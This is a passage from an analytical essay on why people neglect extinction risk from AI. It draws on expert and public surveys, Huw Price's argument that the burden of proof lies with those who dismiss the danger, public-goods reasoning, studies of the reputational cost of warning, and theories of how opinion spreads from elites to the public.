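| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.6% |

If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, so even the leading risk got only about twice the share expected by chance. The experts may still have agreed about the facts, because the five worst risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale of severity, and people faced with a near tie will pick different winners. But a member of the public who asks what experts fear most from AI will hear many different answers. Few of those answers need involve extinction, since Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, and humanity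 could survive either.

### What people said when they rejected a warning

Rethink Priorities asked Americans why they disagreed with the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company leaders called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023) reports the reasons given by the 342 people who disagreed, out of 1,101 recruited. A single answer could count under several headings.

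| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common reason does not show how dangerous people thought AI was. Many objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, but someone who finds that comparison excessive can still want governments to regulate AI. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people (43.3% versus 27.8%), often with climate change in mind.

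The 23.4% figure is also easy to misread. One reader of the post took it to mean that only 23% of people disbelieved in extinction from AI, and Moss replied that it covers only those who had rejected the statement. An earlier Rethink Priorities survey measured disbelief directly, and 13% of respondents put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero.

The people who answered "not yet" show most clearly how hard it is to judge a danger without precedent. One had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and observed that 39 years later everyone was still here. Another wrote, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages". Both were reasoning from the evidence they had, but the weakness of current systems makes it safe to wait only if AI will improve slowly or if people can fix the problem quickly once it appears. Hardly anyone stated either assumption,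 and Siri's performance in 2023 was poor evidence for both.

Moss and Sleegers warn that people may not know their real reasons and may make up plausible ones afterwards. Someone who finds the subject unpleasant, for example, could sincerely say that climate change is more urgent.

### Whether people just think extinction is unlikely

In April 2023, the evidence seemed to strongly support the simpler explanation, that people are unconcerned because they think extinction is unlikely. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of American adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. About 72% worried little or not at all in daily life about any negative effects of AI.

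Polls from September 2026 gave very different results. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September, when warnings from AI company staff were prominent in the news. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, with 17% thinking it almost certain, 20% seeing a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The survey also covered five other rich countries. Across all six, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk, and between 22% and 33% saw a very low risk or none, according to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) from the Ukrainian outlet irtafax.

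The 22% and 63% figures are not directly comparable, because the 2023 question set a deadline of 50 years, whereas Politico's summary of the later poll, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, was that AI could destroy humanity "one day". A better comparison for the 63% is a YouGov poll that set no deadline, taken at about the same time as the Rethink Priorities one. In that poll, 44% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause extinction, so wording alone can double the result. The rise from 44% to 63% is probably partly real, but those two polls also offered different answer choices.

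Polls that repeat a question about concern also show an increase, though not in every group. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of American liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a poll published on 30 September 2026, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A person can be very concerned about something they consider unlikely, so these results don't show how probable people think the threat is.

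So the belief that the risk is improbable now explains why perhaps a quarter to a third of people in these countries don't talk about it. That belief may still explain most people's attitude to asteroids, which the polls didn't cover. It cannot explain why people who tell pollsters that AI poses a significant risk to humanity don't talk about it, unless their answers mean very little.

Those who think the risk is small also have some credible support. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament on existential risk in which forecasters gave AI roughly a 3% chance of causing extinction this century. Someone who puts the chance at 1% is closer to those forecasters than many prominent campaigners are.

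### How improbable is improbable enough

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that low probability is a bad reason to ignore a danger of this size, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail, and they argued for hours against launching. One NASA manager replied that he was appalled, and the engineers' own managers then overruled them. NASA's management claimed to aim for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price thinks a technology that could kill eight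 billion people should meet a far stricter standard than either. As a very crude upper limit, he suggests the risk in commercial aviation, which he puts at about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

Price concludes that the burden of proof falls on those who want to set the danger aside. Suppose a sceptic is 99% sure that AI poses no risk of extinction, but allows a 1% chance that the median researcher's estimate of 5% is right. The sceptic's overall estimate should then be 1% of 5%, or 1 in 2,000, which is 5,000 times Price's limit.

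One objection is that the engineers had evidence about real seals, while nobody has objective probabilities for AI. Price replies that the difference is one of degree, since there were no large trials of cold launches either, and that decision-makers often have to work with rough expert judgement. He is right that they cannot wait for perfect numbers, but the difference is very large. The engineers had helped design the system whose failure they predicted, and Price accepts that the link between AI experts and a future technology is much less direct.

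A more troublesome objection is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to produce an immense benefit. The story is almost certainly false, but the stranger can keep promising more until even a tiny chance that it is true seems to outweigh the loss of the wallet. People who let the size of a benefit make up for its low probability therefore appear open to exploitation by anyone who promises enough.

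If people applied Price's principle mechanically, they could never approve a new technology. As Price puts it, NASA's version of this complaint would be "When do you want us to launch—never?" A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing seven astronauts means 0.00007 expected deaths. To keep the expected deaths from extinction that low, the chance of extinction would have to be about 1 in 100 trillion, and no study of any new technology could establish that.

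He answers first that, in practice, people should consider the expertise of whoever is giving the warning, which rules out the stranger. His second answer is that the mugging depends on tiny probabilities, whereas the probabilities claimed for AI are "very far from tiny". The second answer seems right. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites the 2023 survey as showing that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, and taking a 10% chance of death seriously requires no exotic reasoning. But this answer is only as reliable as those estimates, and it won't persuade someone who thinks the researchers were guessing.

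Price's argument is also more useful for deciding whether to investigate a danger than for deciding what to do next. A few people who rejected the 2023 statement thought AI could improve humanity's chances of survival. If they are right, halting AI could be a catastrophic error too, and the burden of proof would be less one-sided.

### Why preventing extinction is worth little to any one person

People who accept all this still have a reason to leave the work to others. Safety from extinction is what economists call a public good, because nobody can exclude others from it and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Bostrom argued in his 2002 essay that reductions in existential risk are global public goods, so markets will probably supply too little of them.

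With 8 billion people alive, a measure that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, close to the figure that American government agencies use, the measure would be worth $80 billion. But it would lower each person's own chance of dying by only one in a million, so it would be worth only $10 to each person.

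If the measure cost $1 billion, it would return 80 times its cost, and an equal share would be 12.5 cents a person. But someone who cares only about their own survival wouldn't pay more than $10, and would rather pay nothing while others paid. Countries face a milder version of the problem. A country with 1% of the world's population would receive $800 million of the benefit, so it would lose money by paying the whole cost alone. A country with 4%, roughly the share of the United States, would receive $3.2 billion and should be willing to pay the whole cost. If the measure cost $5 billion, even that country would refuse, although the world would still get back 16 times the cost.

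The example leaves out future generations, who cannot pay or vote. It also assumes that governments plan centuries ahead. The American judge Richard Posner, who wrote a book on catastrophic risk, has pointed out that politicians with short terms have little reason to prevent rare disasters. A disaster with a 1% chance each year has only about a 4% chance during a four-year term, so a leader who spends money to prevent it will usually leave office with no visible result.

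The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls the neglect of rare catastrophes the "tragedy of the uncommons", in contrast to the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared pasture. He blames the lack of memorable examples, numbness towards large numbers of victims, and weak deterrence. Courts discourage dangerous conduct by making people pay for the harm they cause, but no company could pay for a global catastrophe, and no courts would remain after human extinction.

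Saeri and colleagues describe the same problem among AI developers. A company that slows down to make its systems safer loses business, while most of the benefit goes to others.

Reducing existential risk is a global public good, so people have an incentive to let others pay for it. This explains underspending better than it explains lack of attention. A stable climate is also a global public good and creates the same incentive, yet climate change was the most common answer when Britons named possible causes of extinction.

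### Whether learning about it is worth the trouble

People who can do little about a risk have little reason to study it, which is an example of rational ignorance. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that voters have little reason to study politics, because one vote almost never decides an election. The same reasoning applies to extinction. Suppose it takes ten hours to work out whether the measure in the example is a good idea, and an informed person's support would raise the chance of it happening by one in a million. The person's expected benefit is then a millionth of $10, or a thousandth of a cent, so it makes more sense to spend the ten hours on almost anything else.

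For someone who values other people's lives as much as their own, the ten hours are worth a millionth of $80 billion, or $80,000. Most people are neither that impartial nor entirely selfish. Someone who gives strangers a thousandth of the weight they give themselves would still get about $80 of value, enough to make ten hours a close decision. So rational ignorance is a good explanation for people who care only about themselves, and for people who think their support would make no difference.

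A lack of practical use cannot by itself explain why people rarely talk about extinction. Most people cannot influence a foreign war or a football match, yet they follow both closely because the subject interests them or because their friends talk about it.

### Feeling powerless

People may avoid a subject because they find it unpleasant to think about something they cannot change. This could explain why people in the experiments mentioned earlier avoided learning about problems that seemed large and complex. The evidence is indirect, since complex problems also take more work to understand.

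In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, people who expected AI to do more harm than good overall were more likely to worry about it day to day. This link was stronger than the one between worry and expecting extinction. Rethink Priorities suggested that people may feel more control over ordinary harms, such as losing a job, and so spend more time thinking about how to adapt. This is conjecture, and the same report gives two other explanations: job losses are easier to imagine, and a general question about harm captures many worries at once.

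Many experts think the public has little power over AI risks. In the Delphi study, experts rated users and other affected people highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all 24 risks, but only minimally to moderately responsible for dealing with most of them. They gave the main responsibility to AI developers and governments. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". If they are right, feeling powerless about AI is not a bias.

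Such people can still support action by others, and most do. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so trust in the industry doesn't explain why people leave the problem to others. However, agreeing with a pollster takes a few seconds and doesn't show that anyone would call a representative.

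Researchers could directly test whether powerlessness suppresses attention by giving everyone the same account of the danger and telling only some of them about a realistic action, such as contacting a legislator before a close vote. If it does, the people told about the action should choose to read more about the danger. If they only contact the legislator more often, they were already paying attention but did not know what to do.

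## What it costs to be the one who warns

Most people can do little about extinction, but experts who see a danger can at least warn others. This may still be hard, because a warning can damage their reputation, or they may expect it to. If experts keep quiet for this reason, the public may hear little about a danger that many of them take seriously in private.

### When a warning pays

Suppose an expert believes that a disaster has probability *p*. If she warns of it, she gets credit *C* if it happens and blame *B* if it doesn't. If she says nothing, her reputation stays the same. On average, warning changes her reputation by *pC* − (1 − *p*)*B*, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *C*). When credit and blame are equal, she gains on average only by warning about disasters that are more likely than not.

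Society benefits from a warning at a much lower probability of disaster than the expert does. Suppose a new virus has a 5% chance of killing a million people, and a $10 billion vaccine would save them all. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is $500 billion, 50 times the cost of the vaccine. The vaccine would be worth buying at any probability above 0.1%. Between 0.1% and 50%, society gains from a warning that the expert would lose by giving.

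Enough credit for being right could remove this conflict, but for rare disasters it would have to be enormous.

| Probability of the disaster | Credit needed for each unit of blame |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

People may also blame an expert for staying silent before a disaster. If that blame is *S*, the threshold becomes *B*/(*B* + *C* + *S*), which is a third when all three are equal. But people can't blame her for hiding a worry they don't know about. Experts who publicly reassure people are more exposed to blame. An interviewee in *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), a study of the harms that forecasts can do, recalled that during the 2008 financial crisis shops were still selling a book by Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank. The interviewee remembered the book as predicting no recession for 50 years.

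Credit for a correct warning is less certain than in the model. The same interviewee pointed out that people may accuse a forecaster who was right of causing the event. A successful warning can also prevent anyone from confirming that it was correct. If a government shuts down an AI system because of a warning, nobody will find out whether the system would have done harm. If half of all correct warnings ended this way, and the credit and blame were equal in size, even an expert who was certain of the danger would expect as much blame as credit.

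Extinction is the extreme case. Credit is worth nothing if nobody survives, so *C* is zero and the threshold is 100%. An expert who cared only about her reputation would therefore never warn of extinction, however likely she thought it was. Nobody would be left to blame her for staying silent, either. At best, a near miss or a smaller disaster might earn her some credit.

The expert presumably also wants to live, but this gives her little extra reason to warn. Suppose that looking like a doomsayer is as bad for her as losing $1,000. If she values her life at $10 million, her own survival would justify the warning only if the warning lowered the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 10,000, which is a lot for one person's warning. Experts who do warn of extinction therefore probably care about other people, overestimate their influence, or expect little damage to their reputation.

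### What people say they would do

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies, with 5,342 participants, testing whether fear of blame makes people reluctant to warn. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that a virus would emerge within three years and kill millions. They could warn society and recommend a $10 billion vaccine. The researchers told half that the warning would be public and half that it would be anonymous.

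On a scale from 1 to 7, people's likelihood of warning averaged 4.56 in public and 5.25 anonymously. Their concern about blame averaged 4.12 in public and 2.90 anonymously. The researchers had assured both groups that decision-makers would take the warning seriously, so an expectation of being more persuasive probably doesn't explain why people were more willing to warn anonymously.

If people avoid warning publicly because they fear being wrong, they should mind it less when the disaster is likely. Caviola and colleagues tested this by asking 539 Americans to imagine warning about a storm. Some read that the storm had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and the others that it had a 99% chance of killing one million, so the expected deaths were almost equal. The warning would be public unless the participant gave up a quarter of a month's income to make it anonymous. A separate study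 asked 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences about warning of two AI risks that were equally important to prepare for. One was severe but unlikely, and the other was moderate but likely.

| Who answered | What they rated | Unlikely, severe risk | Likely, milder risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| American public | Willingness to pay for anonymity | 3.67 | 3.24 |
| American public | Fear of blame | 4.39 | 3.65 |
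| AI researchers | Worry about criticism | 3.56 | 2.96 |

The storm results fit the model, but participants may have feared ridicule because the disaster sounded absurd rather than because it was unlikely. No storm in history has killed anything like 100 million people. Telling a third group about a 1% chance of a million deaths would help separate the two explanations. The researchers did not vary probability alone because the expected harm would then have differed as well.

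The result for AI researchers has a similar weakness. A machine-learning researcher might expect more criticism for talking about catastrophe than about job losses because of how colleagues view the subject, regardless of how likely catastrophe is. The question also measured worry about criticism, and worried researchers may still speak up.

The 381 people in China who answered the storm question were more willing than Americans to pay for anonymity, whether the storm was likely or unlikely, and they were particularly concerned about blame. Caviola and colleagues suggest that a more collectivist culture may make people care more about what others think. Some Chinese participants may have been thinking of official punishment rather than lost standing.

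The researchers also asked 498 elected local officials in the United States to imagine that only they knew of a threat to their municipality's revenue, either a 1% chance of losing $100 million or a 99% chance of losing $1 million. The officials would write about it in the local newspaper, either anonymously or under their own names. Caviola and colleagues report that the officials favoured anonymity more for the unlikely loss. The average scores on a five-point scale were 3.87 for the unlikely loss and 4.14 for the likely one, which fits that conclusion if higher scores meant a stronger preference for signing. If so, the officials mostly wanted to sign in both situations, which is understandable because they need voters to know their names.

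The studies show a fairly consistent but modest reluctance to warn publicly. The gap between public and anonymous warnings about the virus was about a ninth of the scale, and even the people who had to warn publicly scored above the midpoint. The choices were also imagined, so nobody gave up a quarter of a month's income or risked a career. A person who has spent 20 years building a reputation may guard it more carefully than someone who has just imagined having one. But a real expert may also feel a duty to warn that an online participant does not.

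All ten studies come from one team, and the paper doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal. One co-author's CV omits it (Lewis, 2025), and Caviola's publication list showed no journal for it in May 2026. Independent researchers could cheaply repeat the comparison between public and anonymous warnings.

### Blame after a false alarm

People who fear being blamed for a warning may be right. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew when making it. Caviola and colleagues found that people thought a decision to warn was less justified if the disaster never came. Judges and lawyers showed the same bias, although their work often requires them to assess what was reasonable at the time.

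Some loss of trust after a false alarm is reasonable, but it should be small if the warner gave a low probability. Suppose a stranger warns of a 5% risk, and you think she is equally likely to be careful or alarmist. Such warnings come true 5% of the time if she is careful and 0.1% of the time if she is alarmist. Your confidence that she is careful should fall from 50% to 48.7% if nothing happens, and rise to 98% if the disaster occurs. On average, a careful warner would gain trust from listeners who reason this way, because a 5% chance of gaining 48 points outweighs a 95% chance of losing 1.3.

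The incentive to stay silent therefore depends heavily on how people react to false alarms. Listeners who reasoned this way would reward honest warnings of survivable disasters and punish overconfidence. If the stranger had claimed a 90% chance of disaster and nothing happened, your confidence in her should fall to about 9%.

In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a short story by Kat Woods, a boy repeatedly warns villagers of a 5% chance of a wolf. They stop coming, and a wolf eats them all. If the boy's estimates are right, there is a better than even chance that his first 13 warnings will all be false alarms. The story argues that people dismissed warnings about pandemics before COVID-19 because earlier outbreaks such as SARS and H1N1 had not become global pandemics. H1N1 did become a pandemic in 2009, but it was milder than many people had feared, so it is a better example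 of an exaggerated fear than of a false alarm.

Villagers can also have good reasons to stay home. In the LessWrong discussion *how much should the ideal person cry wolf*, a commenter imagines a shepherd who loses 100 times as much from a wolf as from giving a warning, while his neighbours lose only ten times as much from a wolf as from responding. The shepherd should warn when the chance of a wolf is above about 1%, but the neighbours should come only when it is above about 10%. If he keeps warning them of 5% risks, they will learn to ignore him, even if nobody is biased and he never lies. Some blame for false alarms may therefore be useful, since it discourages people from spending others' time and money on dangers that mainly threaten themselves. Extinction is unusual because it threatens everyone, so the warner and the audience have much the same stake in preventing it.

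Research on weather warnings hasn't settled how much damage false alarms do. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a study of flood warnings, reports that some earlier work supports the "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms make people ignore later warnings, while many other studies have called it a myth. It adds that weather services' warning thresholds make sense only if the effect exists. If false alarms didn't reduce trust, forecasters should presumably issue warnings at much lower probabilities.

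Campaigners against nuclear weapons offer some hope to anyone who fears being wrong for a long time. They have warned of nuclear war since at least the 1960s, and many people still take the danger seriously, perhaps partly because the weapons plainly exist. Caviola and colleagues found that people are more willing to warn when there is objective evidence of a risk, as there would be with an asteroid visible in the sky. If the asteroid then misses, few people will think the warner imagined it. Someone who warns about future AI systems on the basis of a long argument has much less protection from that suspicion.

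### Stating the odds

A warner can try to limit the blame by saying how unlikely the disaster is. In another of the *Crying wolf* studies, when the disaster didn't occur, participants considered the warner more trustworthy and less to blame if the warner had stated its probability. But two of the same researchers have also found a disadvantage to stating the probability.

In *Low Probability, Low Credibility*, Neto, Lewis and Caviola (2023) asked 389 policymakers to rate statements from an imagined United Nations report on climate change. The policymakers found a 5% chance that temperatures would rise by at least 6.3°F less credible than a 95% chance that they would rise by at least 3.8°F. The effect was similar among 37 judges and 271 lawyers, and fairly small in both groups, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. Among 201 doctors reading about a treatment, the effect was 0.59 standard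 deviations, and the low-probability estimate also influenced whether they would recommend the treatment differently from the high-probability one.

The content of the forecasts doesn't seem to explain the difference. A 5% chance of warming by at least 6.3°F is practically the same claim as a 95% chance of warming by less than that. Neto and colleagues rotated these wordings between participants, so that low probabilities went with small rises as well as large ones, and participants still found low probabilities less believable. An expert could exploit this by saying she is 95% sure the disaster won't happen. People would probably believe her, but they might not realise she was warning them.

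Weather research looks more encouraging. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found people more likely to trust and follow warnings that include a probability. This need not conflict with the findings of Neto and colleagues, who compared low probabilities with high ones. A low probability could be less convincing than a high one but still better than none. People can also learn what weather probabilities mean by comparing many forecasts with what happened, which they can't do with forecasts of extinction.

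Stating a low probability may protect an expert's reputation if the disaster doesn't happen, but make her warning less persuasive. An expert who worries mainly about her reputation should therefore state it, while one who worries mainly about the danger may be tempted to omit or exaggerate it, and will look much worse if she does and nothing happens.

### How one warning can lead to others

Caviola and colleagues found that people were much more likely to warn about an unlikely large-scale risk if they would not be the first, since others would share the blame if they were wrong. This can produce a warning cascade, in which each public warning makes the next person more likely to speak up.

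Imagine ten experts who differ in how many others must warn of a risk before they will. The first needs none, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first expert speaks, then the second, and eventually all ten have spoken. If the second expert needs two earlier warnings instead of one, the first speaks and nobody follows. The average number of earlier warnings needed rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of warnings given falls from ten to one. A survey of how willing experts are to speak could barely distinguish the two groups.

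The payoff model shows where such thresholds might come from. Suppose a lone warner would get as much blame for a false alarm as credit for being right, and that additional warners split the blame equally but each get full credit. The first warner then needs to think the chance of disaster is above 50%. The second needs only 33%, the third 25%, the fourth 20% and the fifth about 17%. If five experts put the chance at 60%, 40%, 30%, 21% and 17%, all of them will speak. But if all five put it at 45%, none will, although they are more worried on average.

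This depends on people sharing blame more than credit. If they shared both equally, every expert would still need a 50% chance of being right before warning, and earlier warnings would make no difference. It seems plausible that blame is shared more, since a person who was wrong along with many respected colleagues has a good excuse. But the first to warn of a real disaster may get most of the credit, which would give some experts a reason to warn sooner.

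Caviola and colleagues simulated experts who differed in how likely they thought the disaster was. Those who thought it very likely spoke first, and their warnings could start a cascade. The simulation supports the logic of the argument, but it can't show that real experts behave this way.

The clearest evidence that experts had been reluctant to warn first would be that some had privately held the same view for years and spoke only after others did. A growing number of warnings isn't enough, because experts might all be responding to the same new evidence, such as a sudden advance in AI. They might also have changed their minds because they trusted the first warner's judgement. In that case the later warnings could add much less evidence of a risk than the same number of independent warnings would, and a mistaken alarm could spread as easily as a correct one.

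An open letter can help when experts are waiting for others to speak. In the group of ten where only one expert spoke, each would have spoken if the other nine did. If an organiser privately collects all ten signatures and publishes them together, nobody has to go first, and critics can't easily single out one person for blame.

Caviola and colleagues also recommend anonymous warning systems that would publish an expert's evidence and qualifications but not their name, and regular reviews in which institutions ask experts to list every risk they see, including speculative ones. An expert answering a routine question looks less like an alarmist. Anonymity seems less useful if the public mainly responds to famous people, since it would hide that a famous person gave the warning.

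### Whether warners suffer in practice

There is less evidence about real careers than about imagined ones. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, argues that scientists who raise catastrophic risks may face disapproval both as doomsayers and for their unconventional views. There is little data on new and rare dangers, so anyone who studies them has to speculate, which other scientists may regard as poor work. Price compares these scientists to researchers on cold fusion, the idea that nuclear fusion can occur near room temperature, which most physicists rejected after a famous claim in 1989. Early asteroid research also met ridicule.

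Scientists lose little by ignoring a harmless false theory, so ridicule may be an easy way to keep out bad ideas. But ridicule does great harm if it also keeps out a correct warning of catastrophe.

Price notes that inside an organisation, other departments can resent the attention and money a safety team receives, and people whose interests are at stake may attack the character and motives of anyone who gives a warning. He thinks institutions should protect experts from this, for example by denying hospital managers the power to overrule doctors on critical care. The engineers who argued against launching *Challenger* did not have this kind of protection.

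Experts may also discourage one another from warning. An interviewee in *Good intentions, unintended consequences* said that after inaccurate forecasts, all forecasts "get tarred with the same brush", so people dismiss reliable ones too. If one member's false alarm makes people trust a whole profession less, its other members have a reason to keep a colleague quiet, even one who is willing to take the risk.

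An economic model offers one reason famous experts might warn less freely than others, even though their careers are secure. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) considers an expert who can recommend a safe action, whose result reveals little about her ability, or a risky one that may visibly fail. The decision-maker is more likely to follow risky advice if the expert has a better reputation. Under certain assumptions about how much successes and failures reveal, experts with better reputations recommend the risky action less often.

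A warning that calls for costly precautions resembles the risky recommendation, and silence resembles the safe one. If the analogy holds, the people the public would most readily believe have the strongest reason to stay silent. That would be a serious problem if the public waits for prominent people to speak. But Geoffrey Hinton was already famous when he began warning publicly about AI in 2023, and he still won a Nobel Prize the following year. One case can't refute the model, but it shows that a leading scientist can give a warning without ruining their career.

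People may also stay silent for reasons unrelated to reputation. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, participants in a game decided whether to evacuate before a possible disaster and could send signals to their neighbours in a network. They sent more signals of safety than of danger, which strengthened a general tendency to stay. Some may have taken the absence of news as good news and passed that on, while others may have feared causing anxiety and confusion. These explanations are conjecture, but participants who were selfish or inclined to take risks did send more signals of safety. Anonymous warning systems would do little to change any of these motives.

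A proper study of careers would compare the later jobs, grants and promotions of researchers who had similar records before some of them gave a public warning. It would have to account for the people who expect to suffer most, since they will probably never warn. If only scientists with secure jobs and tolerant colleagues speak up, warning will look harmless even if it would have ended other people's careers.

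### When warning raises a person's standing

In communities that value concern about existential risk, a person who gives a thoughtful warning can win friends, respect and perhaps a job. This approval comes immediately, whereas credit for a correct prediction would come only after the disaster.

If the approval is worth *G*, a person gains by warning when *p* is greater than (*B* − *G*)/(*B* + *C*). If credit and blame are equal and the approval is worth 90% of the blame, the threshold falls from 50% to 5%, close to what society might want. If the approval exceeds the blame, a person gains even by warning about a disaster they consider impossible. Approval also rewards warnings about extinction, for which later credit is worth nothing, because the warner can enjoy the approval while everyone is still alive.

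The blame may also be weak because a warning can be hard to prove wrong. A storm forecast for the next three months can clearly fail, but a warning that AI could one day end humanity has no date by which it must come true. Such a warning may still bring immediate ridicule, especially from people who associate it with failed predictions of the end of the world. The person who gives it could therefore lose standing in a university department while gaining it in a campaign group.

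This makes the reputational explanation harder to test. People who mainly fear blame should express more worry anonymously than in public, while those who want approval from a worried community should express more in public. Researchers could ask the same experts for a probability of extinction twice, once anonymously and once for publication under their names, and compare the results across departments, companies and campaign groups. The two effects might cancel out in an average over all of them.

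In a related charge, critics say that AI companies benefit from raising alarm about their own products. A product that could end humanity must be very powerful, so the warning may also advertise it to investors. Warnings can support rules that large companies can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't. They can also give company leaders a prominent place in debates about ethics and regulation, where those leaders have an obvious conflict of interest.

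The charge that warnings about AI serve as advertising for AI companies is reasonable but limited. Companies also have strong reasons to play down danger, since frightened customers may buy less and governments may restrict what they sell. An employee's incentives can differ from the company's, because an employee who warns publicly may lose a job without gaining anything from the advertising. An interest in being believed is a reason to give someone's word less weight, but it doesn't make the claim false. Many people who warn about AI have no stake in an AI company.

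The public can judge a company leader's warning partly by what the leader proposes. A call for rules that would bind only competitors gives people little reason to believe in the danger. A leader who supports limits that would delay their own most profitable product is harder to accuse of advertising, because they are giving up something valuable.

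## How the public takes its views from prominent people

Most people will never read a paper about engineered viruses or advanced AI, so they depend on others to tell them whether to worry. Sociologists and political scientists have studied this dependence since the 1940s, mostly in elections and party politics. Their theories suggest how a few prominent people could change public opinion about extinction, and why many warnings have little effect.

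### From the news to a friend

During the 1940 American presidential campaign, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues repeatedly interviewed voters in one Ohio county to find out how they decided whom to vote for. Newspapers and radio directly persuaded fewer voters than the researchers had expected. Conversations mattered more, especially those with people who followed the campaign closely, whom the researchers called opinion leaders.

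Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz developed this finding into the two-step flow model in a 1955 book. In their account, ideas pass from the mass media to opinion leaders, who add their own interpretation and share them with everyone else. As Trippenbach and colleagues note, other researchers have since found the same pattern in several countries, and much of this influence now happens online.

Opinion leaders in this sense are usually people trusted by those around them, not elites. A senator or a famous scientist can get a warning into the news, but a listener may decide what to make of it only after talking to the friend who seems to know about computers. If that friend dismisses the warning, or has never mentioned the subject, the warning may go no further. So prominent people may need to convince many of these locally trusted people before they can convince the public.

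### Receiving, accepting and answering

The political scientist John Zaller set out a more exact theory in a 1992 book. It has three steps. People receive some of the messages that elites send, they accept some of those they receive, and when a pollster asks for their opinion, they answer with whatever accepted ideas come to mind at that moment. The chance that a message changes someone's opinion is therefore

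chance of change = chance of receiving × chance of accepting once received.

The two chances depend on attention in opposite ways. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they also know more with which to resist them. They can recognise that a claim conflicts with their values, or that it comes from a party they oppose. Here is an invented example:

| Attention to politics | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting | Chance of change |
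|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

People who pay moderate attention to a subject change their minds most, because they hear enough to be influenced and know too little to reject most of what they hear. Those who pay the least attention would accept almost anything they heard about it, but they hear very little.

Much heavier news coverage would change this pattern. If the chances of receiving the message rose to 0.6 for the least attentive people, 0.9 for the middle group and 0.98 for the most attentive, and the chances of accepting it stayed the same, their chances of changing their minds would be 0.54, 0.54 and about 0.20. The least attentive would be three times as likely to change their minds as before, while the most attentive would be about as likely as before. A single open letter that leads the news for a day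 may therefore not reach most of the people it could easily persuade.

The last step in Zaller's theory concerns how people answer polls. He thinks most people don't have a settled opinion on most issues, only a mixture of conflicting thoughts. Suppose someone has one worrying thought about AI and three reassuring ones, and answers according to whichever comes to mind first. She will express worry a quarter of the time. If she hears and accepts two more warnings, she will express it half the time, without ever having consciously changed her mind. This would help explain why Americans' estimates of extinction risk vary so much and seem to have so little connection with what they do.

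### Fame and trust

Zaller's formula also helps explain why people might follow high-status elites more readily than better-informed experts, as Hanson suggests. A famous person's warning reaches more people, which gives it an advantage even if nobody cares about status.

Suppose 60% of the public hears a warning from the head of a large AI company, and 20% of those people accept it. The company head has then persuaded 12% of the public. A little-known scientist might persuade 70% of her listeners, but if only 5% of the public hears her, she persuades 3.5%. She would need to reach about 17% of the public to match the company head.

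These numbers are invented, but low acceptance is a realistic problem for company leaders, since most Americans have little trust in them. Trust also depends on the listener, so a warning from a Democratic senator may seem highly credible to one voter and make another suspicious.

An experiment could separate the effects of reach and status by making sure that every participant reads the warning, whether it comes from a scientist or a company head. If famous people have more influence only because more people hear them, the scientist should now persuade more participants than the company head. If people follow status itself, the company head should still persuade more.

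### Agreement and division among elites

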